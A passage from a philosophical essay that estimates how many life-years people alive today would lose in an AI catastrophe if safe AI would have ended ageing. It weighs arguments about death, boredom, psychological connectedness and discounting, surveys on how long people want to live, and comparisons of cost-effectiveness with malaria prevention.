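Mosakas grants that being dead is not bad in itself. Death can still be bad by comparison, because a life that ends at 34 may contain much less good than it would have if it had continued. An Epicurean could insist that something is bad for people only if they exist at the same time as it does, which the philosopher Shelly Kagan calls the bold existence requirement. Mosakas replies that dying at 20 would then be no worse than dying at 70, and that we would have no reason to prefer a long, happy life to a short one.

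On Kagan's modest version, something can be bad for people as long as they exist at some time. Kagan finds this hard to accept too, because it implies that dying is worse the earlier it happens, and worst after one second of life, yet never existing is bad for nobody. Mosakas answers that never existing isn't an even shorter life, since there is no person who misses out. Anyone who counts the lost centuries of living people but gives no weight to people who never come to exist needs an answer like this. Readers who find it unconvincing have a reason to count future generations as well.

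Doubts about whether death is a harm reduce ordinary and extended losses by the same proportion. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that Epicurus was right that death is not a harm should cut both by a fifth, which leaves the ratio between them at 35. The doubts matter more when comparing AI safety with pain relief, because Epicureans agree that pain is bad.

### Whether the extra centuries would be good

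The best-known argument that extra centuries of life wouldn't be worth living comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who in 1973 discussed a character in a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos has taken an elixir that has kept her at age 42 for 300 years. She has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything, and she eventually refuses to take more and dies. Pereira (2020), in *Is Immortality Desirable?*, describes Williams as the most famous defender of the view that no immortal human life would be worth living.

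Williams's argument depends on what he called categorical desires, which give us a reason to stay alive, such as the desire to raise a child or finish a book. A desire for food is not categorical, because it matters only if we are going to stay alive. Williams thought that someone with a settled character would eventually run out of categorical desires. Her character might change enough to give her new ones, but he doubted that she would then have a reason now to look forward to that later life.

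The philosopher Larry Temkin gives an everyday example of the worry. He has listened to his favourite rock music of the late 1960s and early 1970s so often that it no longer gives him much pleasure. Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that he "try some new music". The bioethicist Leon Kass asks whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more tennis. Adrian Bunn, whom Mosakas quotes, replies that people space out the things they enjoy so that the pleasure has time to return, rather than repeating one activity until they are sick of it. They can also take up new activities.

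These replies deal with repetition better than with Williams's point about character. Someone who has replaced every taste and project several times may not be bored, but it is less clear that their younger self should care about that life. But people change a good deal between 20 and 60, and few 20-year-olds think this is a reason not to want to reach 60.

Kass also thinks that people take life seriously because they know it will end. But stopping ageing would not make anyone immortal, and people could give up the treatment if they tired of living, as Elina Makropulos did. So boredom would limit what people gain from extended lives, but would rarely leave them worse off than dying at the usual age. If life stayed good for another 300 years and people then chose to die, a catastrophe now would deprive them of 300 good years, 7.5 times the ordinary 40. If people enjoyed every year after the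 first 40 only half as much, the 1,400 years would be worth 720 fully enjoyed years, 18 times the ordinary 40.

Nobody has lived long enough to tell us which of these is closer to the truth. Mosakas argues that the sensible response is to live longer and find out, since death is irreversible and the prediction of boredom is speculative. That is a good reason to want the treatment, but anyone estimating the loss today still has to guess how good the later centuries would be.

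### Whether length can make up for quality

In 1927 the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart imagined a life like an oyster's, with very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. If the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years, a long enough life of this kind is better than the best human life. For example, if an oyster's year is worth a thousandth of a good human year, more than 40,000 years as an oyster is better than 40 good years as a person. McTaggart accepted this conclusion, though he expected some moralists to find it repugnant.

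Gustafsson and Kosonen accept a similar conclusion and offer an argument for it, which is easier to follow with invented numbers:

1. Start with 40 years at a quality of 100. Add 10,000 years at a quality of 1, which is barely worth living. This seems no worse for the person, who keeps the 40 excellent years.
2. The average quality is now about 1.4. Replace the whole life with 10,040 years at a quality of 1.5. This seems better, because the total is higher and no part of the life is worse than any other.
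3. If the second life is at least as good as the first, and the third is better than the second, then 10,040 years at 1.5 are better than 40 years at 100.

The second step is the easiest to reject. It removes everything that made the original 40 years excellent and spreads a slightly larger total of value so thinly over the life that no day contains much of it. People who think no amount of mild contentment could replace love or great music will say this makes the life worse, but they then have to give up the idea that the value of a life is a simple sum.

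Judging a life by its average quality instead has worse results. Suppose someone who has lived 40 years at a quality of 100 could live either one more year of suffering, at −50, or 100 more good years, at 50. The year of suffering would lower the average to 96 and the 100 good years would lower it to 64, so we would have to recommend the year of suffering. Living 1,400 years would also count as no better than living 40 at the same quality.

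People who reject McTaggart's conclusion can still accept a ratio of 35 if the extra years are as good as the ones we have now, because the longer life then involves no loss of quality. They should be more careful about accepting it if people could get through a thousand years only by becoming very placid. Multiplying years by quality makes 1,400 years at 3% of normal quality worth slightly more than 40 normal years, but few people would give up the 40 normal years for them.

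### How closely people are linked to their distant futures

Williams's doubt about changes of character also bears on another premise, that distant years matter as much to a person now as near ones. McMahan rejects this premise in *The Ethics of Killing*. On his time-relative interest account, how much a future good matters to someone now depends partly on how strongly they are linked to the future self who will enjoy it, for example by memories, beliefs, character and plans.

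McMahan imagines a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill them within five years. A treatment would give them about 60 more happy years but erase all their memories and radically change their personality. Counting life-years makes the treatment an obvious choice, yet many people would hesitate or refuse. McMahan's account also explains why death may be less bad for a newborn than for a 20-year-old. The newborn loses more years but has hardly any psychological links to the adult who would have lived them.

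Gustafsson and Kosonen show how to calculate with such links. They divide a life into yearly stages and let w be the strength of the link between one year and the next. If links weaken by multiplication, a year that lies n years ahead has a weight of w<sup>n</sup>. The value of n equally good years to the person now is then:

w + w<sup>2</sup> + … + w<sup>n</sup> = w × (1 − w<sup>n</sup>) ÷ (1 − w)

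As n grows, this approaches w ÷ (1 − w), so even an endless life has a finite value. If, for illustration, people keep 99% of the link each year, an endless life is worth 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99 present years, only about three times the 33 or so that a 40-year life is worth. The table applies the same method to an extended life with a 0.07% yearly chance of dying.

| Share of the link kept each year | Value of 40 more years | Value of an extended life | Ratio |
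|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 1,400 | 35 |
| 99.99% | 39.9 | 1,250 | 31 |
| 99.9% | 39 | 590 | 15 |
| 99% | 33 | 93 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 17 | 19 | 1.1 |

A yearly loss of 1% is not extreme. At that rate, a 60-year-old still has about two thirds of the link to their 20-year-old self, which may be too high for memories and too low for character. But after 1,000 years, only about 0.004% of the link would remain. With a 10% chance of an extended life, the mixed baseline of 176 years would shrink to 39 weighted years, compared with 33 for someone certain to have an ordinary lifespan, so the chance of living for centuries would raise the loss by less than a fifth.

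The result depends on a simplifying assumption by Gustafsson and Kosonen that a person at each yearly stage directly remembers only the stage before. Real people remember some things directly for decades. If a fifth of the link never faded, because people kept their language, temperament and a few treasured memories, and the rest faded by 1% a year, an extended life would be worth about 354 present years. The 40-year life would be worth roughly 34, about a tenth as much.

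Life might also get better quickly enough to compensate. Improving by 1% a year would almost exactly cancel a 1% yearly loss of the link, but after 1,000 years, life would have to be about 21,000 times as good as it is now.

Some philosophers deny that memory and character are what matter in survival. If all that matters is having the same living brain, or an unbroken stream of consciousness, people might remain fully linked to their distant futures however much they changed, and the ratio would stay at 35. Walter Glannon argues that a human brain may not be able to maintain psychological connections indefinitely. Mosakas points out that such a limit would reduce the loss without making the later years worthless to whoever lives them.

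There is also a question about whose point of view an estimate should take. People who reached the age of 500 would care about their 501st year as much as we care about next year. McMahan's account gives that year little weight now because it measures what matters to the person at the time of death. A deprivationist can reply that the same person would have lived all 1,400 years, so we should add up what is good for that person over the whole life. If we are deciding how much someone today should sacrifice for their own distant future, McMahan's approach seems more natural. It is less obvious that a government should ignore most of a citizen's possible life because the citizen will have changed by then. (In either case, the weights are different from a preference for earlier years as such. Someone who spent a century frozen and woke up unchanged would have lost none of the link.)

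### A harm or a missed benefit

Even people who think the extra centuries would be good may hesitate to call missing them a harm. Nobody has ever lived 1,400 years, and we don't normally say our grandparents were harmed by not living that long. On this view, a person who dies in a catastrophe loses only 40 years, and the other 1,360 are a benefit they never received.

People can lose years that depend on a treatment they don't yet have. A man with tuberculosis who was killed by a car in 1945, a few years before he could have had streptomycin, lost the years the drug would have given him. An AI catastrophe would cause the same kind of loss if radical life extension would otherwise have arrived in time. A decision never to build advanced AI is more like a failure to develop streptomycin, which would only have denied the man a benefit.

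The distinction matters only to people who think that harms count for more than missed benefits. If someone gives each of the 1,360 additional years a quarter of the weight of each of the first 40, the total loss is equivalent to 380 fully weighted years, or 9.5 times the ordinary loss. A strict deprivationist weights all the years equally, because on that view the loss depends only on how much better the person's life would have been.

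Comparativism, as Arrhenius (2008) calls it in *Life extension, replacement, and comparativism*, is the view that an outcome is worse if people are worse off than they could have been. Lewis explains in *How much life does a man need?* that a version of this view supports life extension, since people are "comparatively harmed" if they could have had an extended life but didn't. In this version, the value of an outcome is everyone's total welfare minus the amount by which each person falls short of the best life available to them.

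Subtracting shortfalls changes very little for a fixed group of people. Suppose a person could live 0 more years after a catastrophe, 40 without advanced AI, or 1,400 with safe AI. If shortfalls and welfare have equal weight, the three outcomes score −1,400, −1,320 and 1,400. Compared with a catastrophe, safe AI scores 2,800 higher and no advanced AI scores 80 higher. The subtraction doubles both gaps, so their ratio is still 35. It also gives death at a normal age a negative score, only because a much longer life was possible.

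Arrhenius and Lewis both reject comparativism because of what it implies about creating people. In one of Lewis's examples, we can leave a population of one as it is, or make that person slightly better off and add three people with lives worth living. If we add them, we can choose which of the three gets a far better life than the other two. Whomever we choose, the other two could have had that life, so comparativism implies that they are both greatly harmed and that we should add nobody. This is a serious problem for the theory, but not for an estimate limited to people who already exist.

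Lewis argues that life extension is immoral. He gives priority to the worse off, so an extra year matters less morally if it goes to someone who already has a long, good life. Since the universe can support only so much life, he concludes that we should share it among more people. That conclusion involves people who don't exist yet, but priority for the worse off can also apply to people alive today. Suppose the moral value of a life is the square root of its length in years. Saving a 34-year-old who will live 40 more years then adds 2.8, and saving one who will live 1,400 more adds 32. The second rescue adds about 12 times as much value as the first, instead of 35 times, even if every year is equally good for the person who lives it.

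A small survey suggests that many people share some of Lewis's attitude, but only about very long lives. According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, researchers asked 198 members of the British public to choose between possible future populations. Of these, 69% preferred a population of 2 million people living to 100 over one of 64 million living to 75. When the smaller population would live to 200, only 52% preferred it to a larger population with shorter lives.

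### How long people say they want to live

In most surveys, people want much less than centuries of extra life, though we might expect them to want centuries if the extra time would be so valuable. Московская правда's *Россияне хотели бы жить долго, но работать не дольше, чем сейчас* (2026), a Moscow newspaper article from December, reports that 59% of 1,132 Russians aged 18 to 68 would ideally live to 100, while 19% chose an age between 90 and 99 and 16% chose one between 80 and 89. The article does not give the exact question.

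People may give modest answers because they expect to be ill in old age. *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications* (Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a 2024 door-to-door survey that ruled this out by asking 2,003 adults in Singapore how long they would want to live if they could keep their best physical and mental health forever. About 65% still chose 60 to 90 years, and only about 8% wanted to live beyond 120.

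Americans give similar answers when the question doesn't mention health. *Americans can only afford to live to 83, survey finds* (Randall, 2026) reports a survey by a life insurance technology company, which found that the average American wants to live to 88 but expects to run out of money at 83. In September 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 8,750 American adults, "If you had a choice, until what age would you want to live?" They could enter any number up to 200. The median answer was 90, and 5% gave an age of 121 or more.

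People respond more warmly to life extension when it is described as staying young rather than reaching a great age. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports that 61% of 1,000 American adults surveyed for National Geographic said they would pause their biological age if they could. Taken literally, that would stop them ageing and could give them centuries of life. But 64% of the same group would accept a shorter life to avoid physical and mental decline, which suggests that few of them would want a very long but barely conscious life like that of McTaggart's oyster.

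In a survey reported in *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026), 249 Swiss adults could tick as many statements as they liked from a list. About 26% ticked one about living indefinitely in good health, and 24% ticked one about another 100 youthful years. Someone who left a box empty may not have rejected the idea. The researchers also work for organisations that promote freezing people after death. Philosophers, who have presumably thought about Williams's argument more than most people, are divided. In a 2020 survey described in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023), 45% of those who answered would choose immortality and 41% would not.

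*Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (Donner, Fortney and colleagues, 2016) reports the most enthusiastic answers, from an online survey of 1,000 Americans. People could choose to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. When guaranteed both mental and physical youth, 80% chose 120 or more, including 42% who chose to live indefinitely. When guaranteed only one of the two, 65% chose 85. In a second survey, of 1,500 people, 74% wanted to reach at least 120 if guaranteed health, and 57% wanted to without that guarantee.

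About 8% of people in a Singapore survey wanted to live beyond 120, while 80% in a US survey wanted to live to 120 or more, though both surveys asked people to assume they would stay healthy. Rosenthal and colleagues suspect a cultural difference, since earlier research found that people in East Asia want shorter lives than people in the West. The answer options probably contributed too, because an American who wanted to live to 105 had to choose between 85 and 120, while a Singaporean could choose a range from 90 to 120. Because similar questions produced such different results, neither figure reliably measures how much people value extra centuries.

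The answers also reflect what people imagine old age will be like. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* cites a 2018 internet survey of 1,500 Japanese people in which the average desired age was 77.1, lower than life expectancy for either sex. People who wanted shorter lives tended to worry about money, illness and loneliness. Someone who says 90 may therefore be rejecting a frail and lonely life at 110 rather than a healthy one. A person who says at 40 that they want to die at 90 may also feel differently at 89, but none of these surveys followed respondents over time to check.

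How much people's answers about how long they want to live matter depends on what makes a life good. One view is that it is good to get what we want, so a person who sincerely wants to die at 90 gains little from living to 1,000. Another is that it is good to have enjoyable experiences and close relationships, and people can be wrong about how much of a gain more years would be, as they can be about a career or a marriage. Deprivationists who take the second view would count the lost centuries even for someone who doesn't want them now, but they would have to assume that this person will later accept life-extending treatment.

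Surveys may be most useful for estimating how many people would accept a life-extending treatment. If 8% of people took it and lived 1,400 more years, and the rest lived another 40, the average remaining lifespan would be 149 years. If 42% took it, the average would be 611. People who refused could change their minds later, as long as the treatment still worked at their age.

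## Discounting life-years that lie far ahead

Almost everyone would rather have $100 now than $100 in a year. If it makes sense to treat years of life the same way, most of an extended lifespan counts for very little in an estimate made today. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life 500 years from now has less than a millionth of the weight of a year that starts now, however much the person will enjoy it.

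### Reasons for preferring sooner

Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, gives three ordinary reasons for preferring $100 now to $100 in a year. You could invest it and have more than $100 by then. You may be richer in a year, so an extra $100 would matter less. Or something may go wrong in the meantime, such as your death. None of these is a reason to care less about a later year of life that you are certain to have and will enjoy as much as an earlier one. Someone who still prefers the earlier year has a pure time preference.

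Interest and rising wealth matter when we price life-years in dollars, because an extra dollar adds less to the well-being of someone who is already rich. That reasoning doesn't apply to a count of life-years, which involves no dollars. If safe AI made people much richer, their later years would probably be better, which is a reason to give those years more weight.

Uncertainty about forecasts mostly belongs in the probabilities rather than the discount rate. If medicine has a 10% chance of ending ageing, each extra year of life counts as a tenth of a year, whether it lies 60 or 900 years ahead. A discount rate would reduce the weight of the later year far more, even though both years depend on the same discovery. Some uncertainties grow with time, such as whether society will still be able to supply the treatment in 2700. These resemble a yearly risk of death, so we can add them to the mortality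 rate.

The chance of dying is the easiest reason for discounting to count twice, because life expectancy already allows for it. At a constant mortality rate m, life expectancy is 1/m. If we discount each later year by m again because the person may not live to see it, we get 1/(2m), half the right answer. Bostrom avoids this by using the discount rate only for pure time preference.

Using today's risk of dying to discount the lives of people who have stopped ageing is also a mistake. In Bostrom's model, people with 40 years left have a 2.5% chance of dying each year, so they have good reason to be impatient. Ending ageing would remove most of that reason. If we still applied a 2.5% discount rate to the 1,400 years they could then expect to live, we would get only 39 years, and life extension would seem to give them nothing beyond the 40 they already have.

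### The present value of a long life

Suppose the mortality rate is m and the rate of pure time preference is r. A person has a chance of about (1 − m)<sup>n</sup> of living to enjoy a year that lies n years ahead, and that year has a weight of about (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. Multiplying the two and adding up the results for all future years gives the present value of the person's remaining life:

present value ≈ 1 ÷ (m + r)

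This has the same form as the formula for life expectancy with a yearly risk of extinction, so a 1% discount rate reduces an extended life to the same 93 years as a permanent 1% risk of extinction. Anyone who also discounts for weakening psychological links would add that rate to the sum. The table below includes the rates Bostrom calls low (1.5%), medium (3%) and high (5%).

| Discount rate | Value of a 40-year life | Value of a 1,400-year life | Ratio |
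|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 1,400 | 35 |
| 0.1% | 38 | 580 | 15 |
| 1.5% | 25 | 64 | 2.5 |
| 3% | 18 | 33 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 13 | 20 | 1.5 |

Even an annual discount rate of 0.1%, which hardly affects the value of an ordinary life, removes more than half the value of an extended one. At 3%, a 1% chance of catastrophe means an expected loss of 2.7 billion discounted life-years if people would have lived another 1,400 years, and 1.5 billion if they would have lived another 40. Without discounting, the figures are 115 billion and 3.3 billion. At a 3% rate, the estimate therefore depends more on whether the risk is 1% or 10% than on whether AI will end ageing.

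Discounting also makes the chance of radical life extension matter much less. The mixed baseline, which assumes a 10% chance of an extended life, is 176 years without discounting. At a 3% discount rate, it falls to 19.6 years, only 8% more than the 18.2 discounted years for an ordinary life.

At a 3% discount rate, about 71% of the value of an extended life comes from its first 40 years, and less than 5% comes from the years after the first 100. Living forever would be worth 33.3 discounted years, which is less than one discounted year more than living for 1,400 years. The discounted value of life without ageing therefore hardly depends on whether people would live for 1,000 years or a million.

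The formula slightly exaggerates the remaining advantage of extended lives. It assumes that people with ordinary lifespans are as likely to die next year as in 30 years' time, whereas most of them will die late. This makes little difference without discounting, but it matters when discounting gives the early years more weight. With the 2026 life table, people alive today have an average of roughly 22 discounted years left at a 3% discount rate, rather than 18, and the ratio falls from 1.8 to about 1.5.

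Discounting also changes who gains most from an end to ageing. Without discounting, an 80-year-old and a newborn would gain similar amounts, more than 1,300 extra years each. At a 3% discount rate, an extended life is worth 33 discounted years to either of them, while an ordinary future is worth about 7 to the 80-year-old and about 29 to the newborn. The 80-year-old gains about 25 discounted years and the newborn only about four, because the newborn's extra years would not begin for decades.

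### Whether pure time preference is rational

*Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski 2025) quotes the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that the timing of an experience is no reason in itself to care more or less about it. John Rawls agreed. The best argument for this view in Parfit's *Rationality and Time* (1984) is that a pain will hurt just as much when it comes, however far away it is now. Similarly, a good year in the 29th century would be just as enjoyable when it came.

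Parfit tests this argument on an imaginary man called Proximus, who cares more about the near future simply because it is near. Proximus will accept a much worse pain later to avoid a mild one soon, and he does not regret this. People who think we should all pursue our own interests want to call him irrational. But they care more about a pain if it is their own, even though someone else's pain hurts no less. Proximus can ask why they may consider who feels a pain if he may not consider when he feels it.

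Most of us also care whether pain is past or future. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, unable to remember whether he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today, each equally agonizing. He would much rather have had the ten-hour operation, even though that means more pain in his life as a whole. If this preference is reasonable, the rule that timing never matters is false, and critics of Proximus need another objection.

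These arguments make it harder to call impatience irrational, but they don't show that later years are worth less to the person who lives them. Parfit thinks that, on all plausible theories, we should discount for uncertainty but not for remoteness when we work out what is in someone's interests. By that standard, an estimate of how much people would lose in a catastrophe should use a zero discount rate for remoteness, even if many of them would trade distant years for near ones.

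People who think a good life consists in getting what we want can object to a zero discount rate within a life. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) accepts that a dentist's drill hurts as much next month as today, but points out that many preferences are tied to particular dates. Someone may badly want the New York Knicks to win the title in 2022, not just eventually. If satisfying such preferences is part of what makes life good, some discounting within a life is easier to defend than discounting the welfare of people born later. A government that cares about what citizens want could then apply a positive discount rate to each person's own future.

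Ahmed's target is one particular defence of discounting, Parfit's suggestion that we may care less about our distant futures because our psychological links to them are weaker. Ahmed argues that anyone who discounts for this reason will accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. He imagines a woman called Alice who expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday:

1. On Monday, both days seem far off, and a unit on Thursday is worth 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday to her. She gives up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday, which leaves her with 40 and 90.
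2. By Tuesday, Wednesday is close, and a unit on Thursday is worth only 0.2 of a unit on Wednesday. She gives up 40 units on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday.
3. She ends up with 50 units on each day, when she could have had 60.

This can't happen to someone who always discounts at the same constant rate, because the passage of time never changes which of two goods they prefer. But psychological links don't fade at a constant rate. Ahmed compares them to a lump of metal made of two radioactive elements. The less stable element decays first, so the lump decays more and more slowly. Similarly, we soon lose our memories of an ordinary day but keep character traits for decades. So a discount rate based on these links is high for the near future and low for the distant future, like Alice's.

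Ahmed assumes that Alice is equally impatient at all times. Gustafsson and Kosonen question this, because a person's impatience can depend on what is about to happen to her. If a woman knows on Monday that she will lose many of her memories on Thursday, but few before then, she has reason to care more on Monday about Wednesday than she will care on Wednesday about Friday. Podgorski adds that people can avoid losing out in the way Ahmed describes by becoming more patient over time, and that most of us don't think it irrational to change our preferences. The philosopher Craig Callender goes further, arguing that it is often rational to discount at a varying rate.

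The value of a 1,400-year life depends heavily on whether the discount rate stays constant. Suppose a person discounts the next 50 years at 3% a year and applies no further discount after that, so that a year 900 years ahead counts for as much as a year 50 years ahead. An extended life is then worth about 330 years today, instead of 33 at a constant 3%, and the ratio to an ordinary life is about 17 instead of 1.8. Two people who are equally impatient about the next few decades can therefore differ tenfold in their estimates of the loss from a catastrophe.

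### How impatient people are

Studies of behaviour don't settle which rate to use. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by an average of 33% a year, and discounted health more than money. Macroeconomic models usually have rates of around 5%. At 33%, a 1,400-year life is worth about three years and a 40-year life almost as much, so people who discounted at this rate would have little reason to look after their health in middle age.

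Podgorski notes that researchers disagree about how much of this impatience is pure time preference. Someone who takes a smaller sum today may do so because they doubt that the experimenter will pay the larger one next year. Evidence about short delays is also a poor guide to delays of centuries. *Book review*, a discussion of the philosopher Meghan Sullivan's book *Time Biases*, suggests that treating all times equally works well for most activities because they rarely require us to look more than a decade ahead, but that this doesn't show how to treat much longer periods. It is similarly doubtful whether a constant 3% discount rate can be extended to such periods.

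### When each added year is worth less

People might also value later years less because they come on top of many others. Ten more years may matter a great deal to someone who would otherwise live for 30, and much less to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. Bostrom represents this with a standard formula for diminishing value:

value = x<sup>1 − γ</sup> ÷ (1 − γ)

Here x is the number of years and γ, the curvature, measures how quickly the value of extra years falls. At a curvature of 0, every year is worth the same. Bostrom mainly uses 0.26, a typical figure from studies of how people value different lengths of life, and also tries 0.15 and 0.35.

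With a curvature of 0.26 and no discounting, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, rather than 35 times. The ratio is 20 at the lower curvature and 10 at the higher one. Curvature in this range reduces the loss much less than a 3% discount rate does. Bostrom applies the formula to years that he has already discounted, which makes its effect even smaller. The formula then lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 2.0 at a discount rate of 1.5%, and from 1.8 to 1.5 at 3%.

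A curvature of 0.26 may be too low for stakes this large. Someone with 40 years left and this curvature would refuse a coin toss between immediate death and 80 more years, as Bostrom expects most people would. But they would accept one between immediate death and 103 more years, which many people would surely refuse too. On the other hand, using both curvature and a discount rate may count the same reluctance twice. The later years of a life are both the most distant and the last added, so it is hard to tell from people's choices between longer and shorter lives whether they value those years less because they are far off or because they come on top of many others.

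### When impatience favours earlier AI

Discounting shrinks the reward for ending ageing. Bostrom finds that if life after the arrival of superintelligence would be longer but no better than it is now, discounting strengthens the case for AI developers to wait until the technology is safer. If life would also be much better, discounting can weaken that case.

His formula gives the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching superintelligence immediately is better for people alive today than waiting. The table below is for a case in which safety research cuts the risk by a tenth of its current level each year.

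| Quality of life after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk, no discounting | Highest acceptable risk at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 19% | 15% |
| Twice as good | 19% | 25% |
| Ten times as good | 19% | 32% |

Without discounting, nearly all the value lies in the centuries after the launch, so a year's delay does people little harm beyond the chance that they die while waiting. How good those centuries are hardly matters, as long as people live to see them. With discounting, the next few years count for much more. If life after the launch is no better than life now, people lose little by waiting through those years. If it is ten times as good, each year of delay means living one of the years that count most at a tenth of the quality it could have had.

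Discounting favours an earlier launch if life afterwards would be better than life now by more than this factor:

1 + (fall in the yearly death rate ÷ yearly rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls)

In the example, the factor is 1 + 0.024 ÷ 0.105, or about 1.23, so life has to be only 23% better. If safety research cut the risk by 1% a year, life would have to be about 3.4 times as good. In this model, with a 3% discount rate and safety research cutting the risk by 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk never rises above 34%, however good life would be, because people can still have most of that life if they wait a little for the danger to fall.

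The quality of life after AI also affects the size of the loss. At a 3% discount rate, a 1,400-year life that is twice as good as an ordinary one is worth 65 discounted years, 3.6 times the 18 for an ordinary life. Lengthening that life to a million years would add about 1.5 discounted years. For people who discount at this rate, a forecast of how AI will change life in the next few decades is more useful than a forecast of how long they could live.

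### Extinction risk as a source of impatience

Growiec and Prettner study how people's patience changes when they come to believe that humanity may die out. A selfish person's discount rate is roughly the yearly risk of their own death plus the yearly risk of human extinction, since they don't care which of the two ends their life.

People who care about their descendants discount the future less for the risk of their own death, because their children may live to enjoy whatever they save. If the population is stable and people care about their descendants as much as themselves, individual mortality doesn't affect the discount rate. The risk of extinction still does, because extinction would kill the descendants too. On the narrow person-affecting view, children not yet born don't count, so the selfish person's discount rate applies.

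Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who accept that extinction is likely will become more impatient, and so less willing to pay for anything whose benefits come later, including measures to prevent extinction. This is the paradox in their title. Such impatience would help to explain why governments spend so little on prevention, although Growiec and Prettner also think many people dismiss a risk that has never materialised. But they say people may still support a measure they believe will lower the risk, because those people would then expect to live longer and become more patient again.

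This exception covers a large share of the cases that matter. The model shows how extinction risk affects impatience but leaves out spending on prevention, so we have to work out separately how much reducing the risk is worth. For people who have stopped ageing and don't discount for any other reason, removing a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction adds more than 800 years of life each. If the yearly risk is 1%, an equal cut, to 0.9%, adds only about ten years, because the remaining risk will probably kill them anyway. Removing the whole 1% adds about 1,300. A higher risk is therefore a stronger reason to pursue measures that would eliminate it, but a weaker one to pursue measures that would only reduce it slightly.

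The effect is much weaker for people with ordinary lifespans. People with 40 years left gain about 1.5 years from removing a yearly risk of 0.1%, and about 0.8 years from cutting a yearly risk of 1% to 0.9%. The remaining dangers shorten their lives less because most of these people would die of something else first.

The effect of discounting also depends on when the catastrophe might happen. A person who discounts at 3% a year gives about three quarters of full weight to a benefit that starts in ten years, but less than a quarter to one that starts in 50. Discounting is therefore a weaker reason to ignore a catastrophe that AI might cause within the next decade than one that might happen late in the century.

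In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), Growiec and Prettner ask how much a planner acting for humanity as a whole would pay to avoid extinction through AI. They find that even a low risk justifies large spending on safety research. If nothing could remove the risk entirely, the planner might prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work. This planner also counts the welfare of future generations, so we can't infer from this result how much people alive today should pay for their own sake.

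## Giving the same long lifespan to lives saved by other means

The same discount rate and the same chance of radical life extension apply to a person's later years, whether that person is saved from AI or from malaria. If people alive today may live for centuries, so may a child whom a bed net saves from malaria. An estimate that counts the extra centuries only for people saved from AI favours AI safety by assumption.

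Emanuele Ascani applied this rule in *A general framework for evaluating aging research part 1* (2019), a post for effective altruists. Ascani put life expectancy without ageing at about 1,000 years, and so credited a bed net that saves someone's life in Africa with that person's ordinary remaining years, plus 1,000 years multiplied by their chance of living until ageing ends. One commenter added that victims of malaria and of a global catastrophe both lose this chance, and so doubted that counting it should change people's priorities very much.

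This rule is easy to break by accident. *Why effective altruists ought to consider donating to hasten*, a 2026 essay in favour of research on ageing, compares two ways to spend $5,500. One saves a child from malaria, and the other saves an adult from dying of old age by bringing the end of ageing forward by one second. The essay credits the child with 100 more years and the adult with 6,000, which makes the research look 60 times as effective. But if ageing ends in time for an adult alive today, the child will probably benefit too, and should also be credited with nearly 6,000 years. The factor of 60 is right only if ageing ends after the child has died of old age. In that case, nearly all the adults saved would be people not yet born, who are excluded under the narrow person-affecting view.

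### The malaria example

Suppose everyone has a 10% chance of living another 1,400 years. Under the mixed formula, an average person with 40 ordinary years left can expect 176 years, or 4.4 times as many. A young child with 70 ordinary years left can expect 203, or 2.9 times as many. The advantage of AI safety over saving children therefore grows by a factor of about 1.5 (4.4 ÷ 2.9), not 4.4.

| Chance of 1,400 years | Average person's expected years | Young child's expected years | Growth in AI safety's advantage |
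|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 70 | none |
| 1% | 54 | 83 | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 176 | 203 | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 720 | 735 | 1.7 times |
| 100% | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1.75 times |

However likely radical life extension is, it can increase the advantage by a factor of at most 1.75, because it can only cancel the child's original lead of 70 years to 40. Once everyone can expect the same 1,400 years, counting life-years ranks causes in the same order as counting deaths.

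If everyone saved has even a 10% chance of a radically extended life, comparing costs per life-year gives nearly the same result as comparing costs per death prevented. In the earlier example with invented costs, saving an 80-year-old cost $4,000, preventing one expected death from AI cost $5,000 and saving a baby cost $6,000. Counting ordinary life-years reversed that order. If all of them have a 10% chance of 1,400 years of life, a life-year costs about $27 for the 80-year-old, $28 for AI safety and $29 for the baby, which is the same order as the cost per death prevented.

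Published estimates of real costs differ by much more than this. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Eli Lifland puts the cost of saving one existing person at $375 through AI safety and $4,500 through programmes such as bed nets. AI safety is then 12 times as cost-effective per death prevented, and about 7 times per ordinary life-year gained. If both groups are assumed to have a 10% chance of 1,400 years of life, the life-year ratio rises to about 10. If only the people saved from AI were given that chance, the ratio would rise to 30.

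Lifland's figure for AI is very rough because it depends on a guess that $3 billion would remove a hundredth of a 10% risk. If the true cost is ten times higher, saving an ordinary life-year costs $94 through AI safety and $64 through bed nets. Including the chance of an extended life for both lowers the costs to $21 through AI safety and $22 through bed nets. Counting the long lifespan can therefore change the ranking when the costs are close, but a tenfold error in the cost of reducing AI risk matters far more.

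At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 10% chance adds so little to anyone's expected years that AI safety's advantage grows by less than 5%.

### When people's chances differ

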